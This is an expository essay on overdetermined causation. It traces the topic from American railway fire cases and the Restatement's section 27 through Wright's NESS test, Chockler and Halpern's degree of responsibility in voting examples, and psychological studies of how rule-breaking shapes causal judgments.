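Lewis could set symmetric overdetermination aside because he had no firm opinion about it, but judges have to decide whether the owner of a burnt house gets compensation. American courts met the problem mainly in railway cases. Sparks from steam locomotives started fires along the tracks, and sometimes one of these fires merged with another before reaching someone's property. If either fire alone would have done all the damage, the railway could argue that its sparks had made no difference.

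Let R be the railway's fire, O the other fire and H the burning of a house. If the fires merge and either alone would have burned the house down at the same moment, then H = (R or O), and neither fire passes the but-for test.

### Jacob Anderson's land

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co.*, decided by the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1920, Jacob Anderson sued a railway for burning his property in October 1918, when great fires swept through northeastern Minnesota. His original account described a case of preemption. He said that an engine had set fire to a bog beside his land in August, and that the fire smoldered until October 12, when it flared up and burned his property shortly before one of the great fires arrived. The railway answered that fires of unknown origin had come from the west and northwest and would have destroyed everything anyway. Anderson then produced evidence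 that the railway's engines had started those fires too.

The trial judge told the jurors that if the railway's fire had mingled with a fire it had not set, the railway was liable only if its own fire was "a material or substantial element" in the damage. The jury awarded Anderson $2,162.83.

On appeal the railway relied on *Cook*, an 1898 Wisconsin decision. Under *Cook*, a company owed nothing if its fire merged with another that would have done the same damage alone and for which nobody was known to be responsible. The Minnesota judges rejected this rule. They noted that if two railway companies had each set one of the fires, both would owe the full amount, even though either fire was enough. Under *Cook*, a company would escape liability merely because nobody knew where the other fire came from. A Minnesota statute made railways liable for fires from their engines however careful they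 had been, and the judges thought it left no room for such an excuse, though they said they would have reached the same result without the statute. They also doubted that the evidence raised the question, so their answer may concern a slightly different case from Anderson's.

The railway also blamed a long drought and a wind that reached 76 miles an hour. The judges replied that neither could have destroyed the property without a fire. If W stands for the dry, windy weather, the full equation is H = (R or O) and W. The weather passes the but-for test and neither fire does, so a court that used only that test would have to conclude that the weather caused the loss and the fires did not.

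### A fire from the northwest

The Wisconsin Supreme Court limited *Cook* in *Kingston v. Chicago & Nw. Ry. Co.* (1927). Sparks from a locomotive started a fire northeast of Kingston's property, and another fire came from the northwest. The two merged 940 feet from the property and burned his logs, timber and poles, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry*. The jury blamed the railway for both fires. The court found no evidence that the railway had set the northwest fire but still held it liable for the whole loss.

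Justice Owen, who wrote the opinion, treated the fires as equal in size. He did not reject the doctrine that excuses someone whose fire joins one started by lightning. He also thought that a large forest fire might overwhelm a small one so completely that only the large fire should count as the cause. But the railway had to prove that one of these exceptions applied, and it had not tried. The northwest fire was small and a day old, and for a time people thought they had put it out. Owen was "morally certain" that a human being had started it.

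The two courts therefore agreed about a fire of unknown origin, but their reasoning leads to different results when the other fire is innocent:

| The other fire | Minnesota | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Another wrongdoer set it | railway liable | railway liable |
| Nobody knows who or what started it | railway liable | railway liable unless it proves an excuse |
| Lightning started it | railway liable | railway probably not liable |
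| It was far larger than the railway's fire | liable if its own fire was a substantial factor | perhaps not liable |

The arsonist whose match joined a lightning fire would thus have to pay in Minnesota but might not in Wisconsin, even though his match did the same thing to the trees in both states. Owen accepted that an act can be a cause of the damage and that the person who did it may still, in some circumstances, owe nothing because the damage would have happened anyway.

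### Two wrongdoers who excuse each other

Owen's main reason for making the railway pay was that if each of two wrongdoers could point to the other, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss. *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) describes a 1928 Alabama case that illustrates the danger, *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*. A rental company carelessly leased out a car with no working brakes, and the driver carelessly failed to press the brake pedal and ran into the plaintiff. Neither working brakes nor pressing the pedal would have prevented the collision on its own. The court decided for the company, on grounds that would have cleared the driver as well.

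The legal scholar William Prosser proposed a way to hold both the driver and the company liable while keeping the but-for test. He argued that if the car's brakes had worked, the plaintiff could have sued the driver successfully, so the company had destroyed a valuable lawsuit and should pay for it. The driver had likewise destroyed the lawsuit against the company. Robertson finds little support for the idea among academics and even less among judges. It is ingenious, but it changes the injury from broken bones to a lost claim. It also cannot help someone whose house burned in a merged fire partly caused by lightning, because without the negligent fire the owner would have had no one to sue.

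That limit matches Owen's distinction and can be defended. If two wrongdoers had both behaved properly, the plaintiff would have been unharmed. But if the other fire came from lightning, the house would have burned even if the railway had behaved properly, so a payment leaves the owner better off than he would have been without any wrong. The objection to the limit is that the railway did burn down his house, and it escapes liability only by luck, since the lightning had nothing to do with how it behaved.

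### Section 27

The Restatements of the American Law Institute, an organization of lawyers, judges and academics, summarize the law that judges have built up case by case. Section 26 of the Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* makes the but-for test the standard for factual causes of a tort, a wrong for which the victim can sue. The commentary explains that a wrongful act need only be one of the causes, whether the others were innocent, wrongful or unknown. Conjunctive causes therefore need no special rule.

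Section 27 deals with the disjunctive one. As Kohn (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, quotes it, the rule covers several acts each of which, without the others, would have been a factual cause of the harm "at the same time". Each is then "regarded as a factual cause". For the merged fires:

1. Suppose that O had never started.
2. R would then have been a but-for cause of the house's burning, and the house would have burned when it actually did.
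3. R is therefore a cause. Exchanging the fires shows that O is one too.

This is close to the method in Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions of testing one match by imagining the other removed. The words "at the same time" exclude a fire that arrives after the house has burned. Without the first fire, the late one would have burned the house an hour later.

Section 27 replaced the "substantial factor" test, which the first two Restatements had used and which resembles the instruction to Anderson's jury. That test did not tell jurors how to decide whether a fire was a substantial factor. According to Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, it also mixed the factual question of what caused the damage with the moral question of who should pay for it. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court of Massachusetts, persuaded by the third Restatement, went back to the but-for test for most cases,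 including those with several alleged causes.

Section 27 partly follows Minnesota on innocent fires. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, explains that a wrongful fire that merges with an innocent one counts as a cause of a completed tort, but section 27 leaves open how much the wrongdoer owes. The drafters of a later part of the Restatement, on remedies, declined to take a position on that question. They were torn between the principle that a wrongdoer must repair the harm he causes and the principle that he need not pay for what nature would have done anyway.

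Sebok thinks the draft is wrong about harms that come one after the other. He imagines a basketball player with five years left on a contract worth $1 million a year. A careless cyclist ends his career. A year later, just before the trial, the player suffers a disease or a doctor's malpractice that would have ended it anyway. The cyclist owes $1 million if it was a disease but all $5 million if it was malpractice. Sebok sees no reason for the difference, but Owen's argument gives one. The doctor injured a man who could no longer play, so he took no earnings from him. If the cyclist could also stop paying after the first year, the player would lose four years' income because of two wrongdoers and be unable to recover it from either.

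Kohn notes that few modern cases apply *Anderson*, perhaps because investigators can usually tell which cause came first. She thinks infections could revive it. In her example, Ellen, who has asthma, has lunch with two infected colleagues, one of whom knows she is infected and comes anyway. Ellen catches the virus and dies. Section 27 would let her estate sue the colleague who knew, if exposure to that colleague was enough by itself. This example is harder than the fires because the virus that made Ellen ill may have come from only one colleague, with nobody able to say which. In that case, there would not be two sufficient causes.

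### Wright's NESS test

In 1985 the American law professor Richard Wright proposed one test for all these cases, the NESS test. It counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The test resembles Mackie's account of the short-circuit, but Fumerton and Kress (2001) point out in *Causation and the Law* that Wright, unlike Mackie, allows causes in cases of overdetermination, so a second fire does not disqualify the first.

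For the merged fires, the test goes like this:

1. List the conditions that held: the railway's fire, the other fire, the dry wind and a house in their path.
2. Pick some that were enough to burn the house, such as the railway's fire, the wind and the house's position.
3. Take the railway's fire out of that set. Wind and position do not burn a house, so the fire was necessary to the set.
4. The railway's fire is therefore a cause. A set with the other fire in its place shows that the other fire is a cause too.

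If we put both fires into one set, neither is necessary for that set to be sufficient. Each fire still passes the test, because it only has to be necessary in one sufficient set. The but-for test in effect allows only the set that contains everything that happened, which is why it fails when there is a spare cause. When there is no spare cause, the two tests agree, so Wright and Puppe treat the but-for test as a corollary of the broader one.

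Suppose the railway's fire burns down the house at noon and the other fire reaches the ashes at one o'clock. The late fire could burn the house only if the house were still standing then. It isn't, so the late fire does not seem to belong to any complete set, and only the railway's fire is a cause.

### What "sufficient" has to mean

That answer works only if we may insist that the set include the state of the house at one o'clock. Suppose the set instead describes conditions at eleven in the morning, when the late fire is two miles off, the wind is driving it toward the house, the ground is dry all the way and the house is still standing. Given the laws of nature, these conditions guarantee that the house will be gone by early afternoon, because either something else will destroy it first or this fire will. Without the late fire, the remaining conditions don't guarantee this, so the late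 fire is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The test therefore counts it as a cause of the house's destruction, even though it never touched the house.

Fumerton and Kress argue that preemption defeats the NESS test if "sufficient" means only that the outcome follows from the conditions and the laws of nature. Those laws also let us infer causes from their effects. We can infer a flagpole's height from the angle of the sun and the length of the pole's shadow, but the shadow doesn't cause the pole's height. The obvious repair is to require that the conditions be *causally* sufficient, which Wright told them he had meant all along. But a definition of "cause" that relies on causal sufficiency risks being circular.

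They also found a purely logical problem. Suppose N is a set of conditions that guaranteed the fire, and the owner was wearing a blue shirt. Then the condition "either he was not wearing a blue shirt, or N held" is true. Together with the fact that he was wearing one, it implies N, and therefore the fire. Neither is enough alone, so the shirt passes the test. They fix this by excluding any set in which one member contains a complete sufficient set.

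Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, makes the causal reading precise with causal models. Wright had explained in 2011 that causal sufficiency means that all the conditions of a causal law hold, where such a law runs from conditions to result and not back. Beckers treats each equation as a bundle of these laws. The equation H = (R or O) contains two, "if R then H" and "if O then H". He then defines causes in two stages:

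- C is a direct cause of E if C, together with some other actual facts, fixes E by E's own equation, whatever the remaining variables do, and those other facts alone would not.
- C is a cause of E if a chain of direct causes leads from C to E.

For the late fire we need to record which fire burns the house, as Halpern and Pearl recorded which stone hits the bottle. Let RB be 1 if the railway's fire burns it and OB be 1 if the other fire does:

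- RB = R;
- OB = O and not RB;
- H = RB or OB.

The railway's fire ensures that RB = 1, and RB = 1 ensures that H = 1, so its chain is complete. A chain from the late fire would have to pass through OB = 1, but OB is 0. The conditions at eleven o'clock are no longer a problem, because we check sufficiency one equation at a time, and the late fire does not appear in the equation for H. If the fires merge, the second equation becomes OB = O, so both chains are complete and both fires are causes.

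Beckers's account is still circular for a philosopher who hopes to explain causation in terms of something else, because the equations already contain causal laws. The circle is harmless for a court, since experts can testify about how fires spread and the jury can combine that with what happened on the day. But the answer still depends on which variables the model includes, as it did for the two stones. Without RB and OB, the late fire would count as a cause.

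The formal version also exposes a flaw in the original idea, which can count the absence of a fire as a cause of the burning. Suppose the railway's fire never started and the other one burned the house. The absence of the railway's fire ensured that RB was 0, which, together with the other fire, ensured that OB was 1, which ensured that the house burned. The original idea therefore makes that absence a cause. Beckers blocks this by requiring that some alternative to the cause would not produce the same outcome along the same route or part of it. If the railway's fire had occurred, it would have burned the house through RB alone, which is part of that chain, so its absence is not a cause. When the railway's fire does burn the house, the only alternative is its absence, which would lead to the burning through OB as well as RB. Because that is a different route, the fire remains a cause. Beckers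 calls the result the Counterfactual NESS definition. Wright might not welcome this compromise, as he opposes counterfactual analyses.

In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) says that academics generally accept the NESS analysis and that courts increasingly accept it once they know of it. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless used the but-for test to decide two prominent cases.

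### A death after several drugs

*Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned the death of Joshua Banka, who died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years for a dealer if death "results from" the use of the drug he sold. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death but could not say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jurors that a contributing cause was enough.

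The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation. He compared a baseball game won 1 to 0, where the win results from the one home run, with a game won 5 to 2, where nobody would say the win resulted from an early home run the team turned out not to need. He also noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" but did not, and that judges read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor.

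It is easy to read the decision as rejecting *Anderson* for criminal cases, but Scalia stopped short of that. He acknowledged the special rule for cases in which, for instance, one attacker stabs a man fatally at the moment another fatally shoots him. The Court did not need to accept or reject that rule, because there was no evidence that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. With D for the death, H now for the heroin and O for the other drugs, there are four simple possibilities:

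| How the death depended on the drugs | Is the heroin a but-for cause? | Does the 20-year minimum apply? |
|---|---|---|
| D = (H and O): it took both | yes | yes |
| D = H: only the heroin was lethal | yes | yes |
| D = O: only the other drugs were lethal | no | no |
| D = (H or O): either was lethal alone | no | the Court left this open |

The evidence could not distinguish the first row from the third, so the government had not proved its case. Real overdoses are less clear-cut than this, because the effects of different drugs add up by degrees. Still, the decision means that a dealer can avoid the minimum sentence because his customer took enough drugs from other people to die anyway, much as a railway could avoid liability under *Cook*. Scalia answered that the Court's job was to apply the law Congress wrote, and that a 20-year minimum was a strong reason not to read it more broadly.

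### Fired for being a man and for being gay

In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the same test helped the person who relied on it. A county in Georgia fired Gerald Bostock soon after he joined a gay softball league. Federal law forbids firing someone "because of" sex. The employers in the case argued that a man in Bostock's position, if asked why he had lost his job, would say it was because he was gay, not because he was a man.

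Gorsuch replied that people in conversation mention the reason that seems most informative, but the law is not limited to that reason. It is enough if sex was one of several but-for causes, as with the two drivers in his car accident example. Suppose an employer has two employees who are attracted to men and differ only in sex. If he fires only the man, changing the man's sex would have saved his job. The employer's rule is conjunctive, because it requires an employee to be both male and attracted to men to be fired. He cannot avoid liability by citing the attraction to men, just as the railway could not by citing the wind.

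Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected that the comparison changes two things, because a woman attracted to men is not gay. To isolate sex, he argued, we should compare a gay man with a gay woman, and an employer who dislikes gay people would fire both. The dispute is again about which variables to include. For such an employer we can write "fired = gay", an equation in which sex does not appear. But whether someone is gay depends on the person's own sex and the sex of the people he or she is attracted to. If the model includes these two facts, and we change the man's sex but not whom he is attracted to, he is no longer gay and keeps his job. Alito's comparison holds sexual orientation fixed even though it is a link between sex and the firing, and the but-for test does not hold such links fixed. His best reply is that sexual orientation is a basic trait and not a product of the other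 two facts, which we cannot settle by writing equations.

Bostock could not have met the but-for test if the county had had two separate reasons to fire him, each sufficient on its own. If an employer would fire a woman for her sex and would also fire her for stealing, and she has stolen, her sex makes no difference to whether she is fired. Congress dealt with this in 1991 by making it unlawful for sex to be even a "motivating factor" in a firing. If the employer proves that he would have fired her anyway, he has still broken the law, but a court may not order him to pay damages or give her the job back.

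## An election won by more votes than it needed

Most of the cases so far have had two possible causes, and the outcome required either both of them or just one. With more than two, other rules are possible. The winner of an election usually needs many votes but not all the votes he gets.

### From all of them to any of them

Suppose an outcome E occurs if at least m of n events occur. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the i-th event occurs and 0 if it does not. Then E = 1 if X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ m, and E = 0 otherwise, which is called a threshold structure. If m = n, the outcome requires every event and the structure is conjunctive. If m = 1, any event is enough and the structure is disjunctive. With two events, these are the only possible rules. With eleven, there are nine others, including majority voting (m = 6).

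In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern imagine eleven voters choosing between Mr. B and Mr. G. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his supporters could have made him lose 5–6 by switching, so all six votes pass the but-for test. Theorists of voting call such votes "pivotal". In *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014) describe the winning voters in such a case as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for the victory. Majority rule requires only six of the eleven votes, but because five went to Mr. G, Mr. B needed all six of the others, so those six form a conjunctive structure.

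If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of the six votes for him is a but-for cause of his victory. If he wins by more, no vote is, because he would still win if any one voter switched. At 11–0, a switch leaves him ahead 10–1, and at 7–4 it leaves him ahead 6–5.

The 2001 and 2005 versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition avoid this result because they let us suppose that other people voted differently. Under both versions, every vote for Mr. B is a cause of his win, whether he won 6–5 or 11–0. But each voter seems to have mattered less in the 11–0 win, and a definition that only classifies events as causes or non-causes cannot express that difference.

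### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is a number from 0 to 1. An event that is not a cause gets 0. A cause gets 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes we have to make before the outcome depends on it. For one voter in the 11–0 election:

1. If she alone switches, Mr. B wins 10–1, so the result does not yet depend on her.
2. If four others switch first, the vote is 7–4. Her switch makes it 6–5, and Mr. B still wins.
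3. If five others switch first, the vote is 6–5, and her switch makes it 5–6. So k = 5, and her degree of responsibility is 1/6.

In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each winning vote has responsibility 1. In general, if v people voted for the winner and m votes were enough, k = v − m. Suppose all eleven vote for a proposal, and only the number of votes it requires varies:

| Votes required | Structure | Other changes first (k) | Responsibility of each vote |
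|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | conjunctive | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | in between | 2 | 1/3 |
| 6 | in between | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1 | disjunctive | 10 | 1/11 |

The forest fire shows the same pattern with two events. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) assigns the lightning and the match responsibility 1 each if the fire needed both. If either alone was enough, each gets 1/2, because the fire depends on one only after we remove the other.

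These numbers add up to 6 in the 6–5 election and 11/6 in the 11–0 election, so they are not shares. They are easy to mistake for shares because they always add up to 1 in a disjunctive structure. Chockler and Halpern ask whether Suzy and Billy should pay $50 each if their stones hit a $100 bottle together and either would have broken it. American law would often let the owner collect the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. If it took both stones to break the bottle, each thrower has responsibility 1, and treating these numbers as shares of the damages would give the owner $200 for a $100 bottle.

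k + 1 is the size of the smallest group, including this voter, that could have changed the result by acting together, so it measures redundancy. Chockler and Halpern apply responsibility to checking computer systems. If a system must reach a certain condition at least once and does so in three of its states, each of those states has responsibility 1/3, and the system can lose any two of them and still succeed. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "responsibility".

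### What the formula leaves out

A vote for the winner has responsibility 1 in both a 1–0 election and a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern think the voter in the second election could reasonably feel less responsible, since 99 other people helped. The formula depends only on how many votes the winner could have spared, not on how many people were indispensable. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, might distinguish the two elections. If we take the 99 opposing votes as given, it assigns 1 to the lone voter and 1/100 to each of the hundred.

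Unequal contributions are a further difficulty. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern say that each person has responsibility 1/2, and propose weighting the variables so that the first gets more. But the collapse needed both loads, so by their definition each person has responsibility 1. Their weighted formula also gives 1 to both, because the collapse already depends on each load without changing anything else first. The weights would matter if the porch could bear only 50 pounds. Either load would then be enough, and the formula would assign 0.9 to the first person and 0.1 to the second.

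Halpern also considers letting responsibility fall faster, as 1/2ᵏ. A voter in the 11–0 election would then get 1/32 instead of 1/6. The two formulas agree when k is 0 or 1, so cases with only two causes can't help us choose between them.

The answer also depends on what else each voter could have done. If Mr. B's eleven supporters could have stayed home but would never have voted for Mr. G, one vote would have been enough for Mr. B to win. The structure is then disjunctive, and each voter's responsibility is 1/11. Reporting 1/6 for the same ballots means assuming that the voters could have changed sides.

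Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their expected responsibility, given what they knew or ought to have known. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. We can average in the same way when we don't know the causal structure. If we know that the lightning and the match both occurred, and think it equally likely that the fire needed both or only one, the expected responsibility of the match is 3/4.

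### Seventeen votes to two

The philosopher Jonathan Livengood found a problem with the earlier versions of the definition. The example comes from Livengood (2013), in *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios*. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, all 17 of A's voters are causes of the victory and B's two voters are not. Now add a third candidate, C, who gets no votes. B's voters become causes of A's victory:

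1. Suppose eight of A's voters had chosen C. The vote is 9–2–8, and A still wins.
2. If one of B's voters now also chooses C, the vote is 9–1–9, a tie, and A does not win.
3. If she goes back to B, A wins again, even if some of the eight return to A as well.

So under this contingency, A's victory depends on her having voted for B. But it is hard to believe that she helped A win a 17–2–0 election by voting against him, or that having an unpopular candidate on the ballot could make the difference.

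The degree of responsibility barely softens this result. For one of A's voters, seven others have to switch to B before her vote matters, so her degree of responsibility is 1/8. For one of B's voters, eight changes have to come first, which gives 1/9. By this measure, a voter who opposed A is nearly as responsible for his victory as one who supported him.

Halpern's 2015 version avoids the problem by letting us hold other votes only at their actual values. A cause is now a group of voters who could have stopped A from winning by voting differently, with nobody superfluous in the group. If seven of A's voters switch to B, A still wins 10–9. If eight switch, he loses 9–10. Any eight of A's voters are therefore a cause, and each of A's voters is part of one. Halpern writes in the paper that any ten of them are a cause, but eight of the ten would have been enough, so the group fails his own minimality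 condition.

Adding C changes nothing. A group with fewer than eight of A's voters leaves A at least 10 of the 19 votes, so he wins however the others vote. A group with eight or more of A's voters doesn't need any of B's, so B's voters never belong to a minimal group.

Under the 2015 version, a group of people who voted for a loser can be a cause of the outcome. In the U.S. presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, and about 97,000 people there voted for Ralph Nader (Lang 2026, *Causality, Harm, and Elections*). If 537 of Nader's voters had chosen Al Gore instead, Bush and Gore would have tied, so any such group is a cause of Bush's lead. That seems right, because Bush's lead was small enough for those voters to erase, while A had an absolute majority in the 17–2–0 election.

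The 2015 version also has drawbacks. The 17–2 victory has 24,310 separate causes, one for each way of choosing eight people from seventeen, and no single vote is among them. Computing responsibility from a complete list of causes, as Woydt and colleagues propose, would soon become difficult for elections. For a simple majority, we can count the spare votes instead.

The 2015 version can also give counterintuitive results when the voting rules are less regular. Halpern discusses five people on a ranch who vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first does not, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so the group goes on the round-up. The 2015 version counts only the first person's vote as a cause, because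 if the second person had voted for the campfire, the round-up would still have won under the second rule. The earlier versions count all five votes, including the three against. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes are the causes, and he gets that result from all three versions by adding variables for which rule decided the outcome.

In his dissertation, *On Causal Inferences in the Humanities and Social Sciences* (2011), Livengood argued more generally that we should stop judging theories of causation by how well they fit intuitions about cases, and ask what such theories are for. That would weaken his own example too, since it relies on our intuition that B's voters did not help A to count against the earlier versions.

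### Seven polluters

Harm can have the same structure as a vote. Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) gives the example of seven defendants who each discharge one unit of pollution, when five units are enough to cause the injury. Each unit is neither necessary, because the other six would have caused the injury, nor sufficient, because one unit is harmless. In the case of the merged fires, the railway's fire was also unnecessary, but it was sufficient by itself.

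Under the NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, so all seven count as causes. Any defendant's unit is enough when combined with four of the others, but those four are not enough without it. The two remaining units do not change this. Wikisum's summary *Wright* applies the same reasoning to an election in which a candidate needs 51 votes and gets 70. Each of the 70 voters contributed to the victory, though no single voter was necessary or sufficient for it.

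The test gives the same answer for a bare win and a landslide, whereas the degree of responsibility distinguishes them:

| Case | Enough | Actual | Smallest group that could have prevented the outcome | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluters | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Election, bare win | 51 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| Election, comfortable win | 51 | 70 | 20 | 1/20 |

Under the 2015 version the injury has 35 causes, one for each group of three polluters. The polluters should not each pay a third of the damages, because the seven together would then pay more than the victim lost. It would also be odd if each polluter owed less because more companies had joined in. The calculation is useful to a court because it gives every polluter a number above 0, so none can escape liability by pointing to the other six.

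### How people spread the blame

Halpern cites some evidence that people assign responsibility in roughly this way, from 2010 work by the psychologists Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado. In 2012, Ro'i Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado argued that people consider both the number of changes and the number of ways to reach a situation in which the event is critical.

In a plain majority vote, everyone on the winning side is in the same position, so counting ways cannot separate one winning voter from another, but it can separate members of a team with unequal roles. Suppose a team wins a game if Ann succeeds and at least one of Bob and Carl does, and all three fail. Ann's failure would have been critical if Bob or Carl had succeeded. Bob's would have been critical only if Ann had succeeded and Carl had still failed. The formula gives Ann and Bob 1/2 each because one change is enough for either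 of them, but someone who counts the ways will blame Ann more.

That prediction is plausible, but the example does not show that counting explains it. People might blame Ann more because her failure alone was enough to lose the game and Bob's was not.

Halpern thinks that a small change to the definition could capture the number of ways a voter can become critical. In his example, one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, both may split their votes, and all eleven go to Mr. B. The second voter becomes critical only if the first gives Mr. B three, four or five votes. The ordinary formula gives the second voter 1/2, because only one other person has to act differently. He would still get 1/2 if he had a single vote and the first voter had a thousand. If we count ways instead, he gets 3/8, because three of the eight possible changes to the first voter's ballot make him critical.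 With one vote against a thousand he would get 1/1000, which is much closer to what most people would say.

Further work by Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan in 2013 supports the view that causal models help predict whom people hold responsible. Halpern wanted more experiments before anyone decided which version of the measure suits the law. None of these formulas accounts for whether a person did something unusual or broke a rule, which affects people's judgments even when there are only two causes.

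## A motion detector and a rule-breaker

The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own, and she has emailed the professors several reminders. One Monday morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist has to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

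In *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, Knobe and Fraser (2008) told people this story and asked how much they agreed that Professor Smith had caused the problem, and how much they agreed that the assistant had. According to McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, participants overwhelmingly agreed about the professor but not about the assistant. But if there were two pens on the desk, the problem arose only because both people took one. The structure is then conjunctive and each act passes the but-for test, so the equation gives no reason to treat the two differently.

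Causal selection is picking out one of several known causes as "the" cause, or ranking them. Mill thought people did this capriciously, but psychologists have found that in stories like this one, people tend to select the abnormal event, meaning one that is unlikely or breaks a rule. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two variations on the pen story. When the department lets professors take pens too, people are less inclined to say that Professor Smith caused the problem. When assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, and professors are not allowed to but always do, people still tend to name the professor, so breaking the rule matters more in that story than doing something unusual.

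### Two settings for one detector

In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) asked whether one person's misconduct also changes how we judge somebody else. They took the idea from *Carter v. Towne*, an 1870 lawsuit. A man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it somewhere they knew the child could reach it, and the child was injured. The court held that the seller had not caused the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

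Their first experiment, with 60 people, had the same structure. Bill and Sue each acquired one of a pair of bookends, and people rated how much they agreed that each of them caused the couple to own the set, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). When Bill stole his bookend instead of buying it, his average rating rose from 4.80 to 5.97. Sue's fell from 4.40 to 3.37, although she bought her bookend from the same shop in both versions.

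The third experiment varied the causal structure as well. Suzy and Billy work in an office with a motion detector. Suzy is supposed to come in at nine the next morning. Billy is either supposed to come in then too or has been told not to, depending on the version. Both arrive at nine, and the detector goes off. In the conjunctive versions it goes off only if it detects more than one person, while in the disjunctive versions one person is enough. Each of the 234 people whose answers counted read one of the four versions and rated the statement that Suzy caused the detector to go off.

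Icard and colleagues later asked the same question about Billy. They used the detector story and three new ones, in which Billy ignored a signal, broke company policy or stole from a friend. They recruited 480 people and analyzed the answers of the 426 who passed two comprehension checks. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, with Billy's ratings pooled over the four stories.

| Person rated | Structure | Billy follows the rules | Billy breaks a rule |
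|---|---|---|---|
| Billy | both needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Billy | either enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Suzy | both needed | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Suzy | either enough | 4.62 | 4.53 |

When the alarm needs both Billy and Suzy, people see Billy as more of a cause if he breaks a rule, and Suzy as less of one. Psychologists call the first effect abnormal inflation and the second supersession. When either person alone is enough, Suzy's rating hardly changes. The small difference in the last row could easily be chance. Billy's rating falls, which is called abnormal deflation. This effect is the surprising one, because people think Billy did less to set off the alarm if he wasn't supposed to be there.

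Unlikely events have similar effects. In the fourth experiment of Kominsky and colleagues, Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice. In the conjunctive version, he wins if the coin lands heads and the dice total more than a certain number. If that number is 2, he will almost certainly roll high enough, and if it is 11, he almost certainly won't. Alex gets heads and rolls a 12. People rated the statement that he won because of the coin flip at 5.19 when the roll was easy and 2.88 when it was hard. When either heads or a high enough roll was enough to win, the ratings were about the same (4.27 and 4.46). In a second experiment with 370 people, Icard and colleagues asked about the unlikely event itself. People rated it higher than a likely event when both events were needed (5.58 against 4.58), and lower when either was enough (3.89 against 4.67).

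### Imagining the event absent or present

Icard and colleagues explain all of this with one idea. We judge a cause by imagining how things might have gone, and some possibilities come to mind more readily than others, namely those that are likely or that conform to the rules. Let C be the event we are judging, A the other event and E the outcome. P(C) is the chance that someone imagining alternatives will imagine C occurring. It is not quite the probability of C, because a rule against C also lowers it. P(A) is the same thing for A. The judgment then goes like this:

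1. With chance 1 − P(C), we imagine C absent. We keep A as it was and check whether E would have failed to occur. This is the but-for test, and it measures how necessary C was.
2. With chance P(C), we imagine C present. Now we let A vary too, so that it occurs with chance P(A), and check whether E still occurs. This measures how sufficient C was.
3. We repeat this a number of times. The strength of the cause is the share of checks that succeed.

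In the long run, this gives

strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

When both events are needed, removing C always prevents the outcome, so C's necessity is 1. C brings about the outcome only if A also occurs, so C's sufficiency is P(A). C's strength is therefore 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A), which equals 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)).

When either event is enough for the outcome, removing C changes nothing because A also occurred, so C's necessity is 0. Its sufficiency is 1, since C guarantees the outcome whether or not A occurs. C's strength is therefore P(C).

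Suppose that P(A) is 0.5:

| | C is abnormal, P(C) = 0.1 | C is normal, P(C) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed: 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)) | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Either enough: P(C) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When an act is forbidden, we mostly imagine it not happening, and in those cases we apply the but-for test. The act always passes this test in the conjunctive structure and always fails it in the disjunctive one, so applying the test more often makes the act look like a stronger cause in the first and a weaker cause in the second. The formulas also explain why Billy's conduct affects Suzy's causal strength only when the detector needs them both. If Suzy is C and Billy is A, P(A) appears only in the conjunctive formula.

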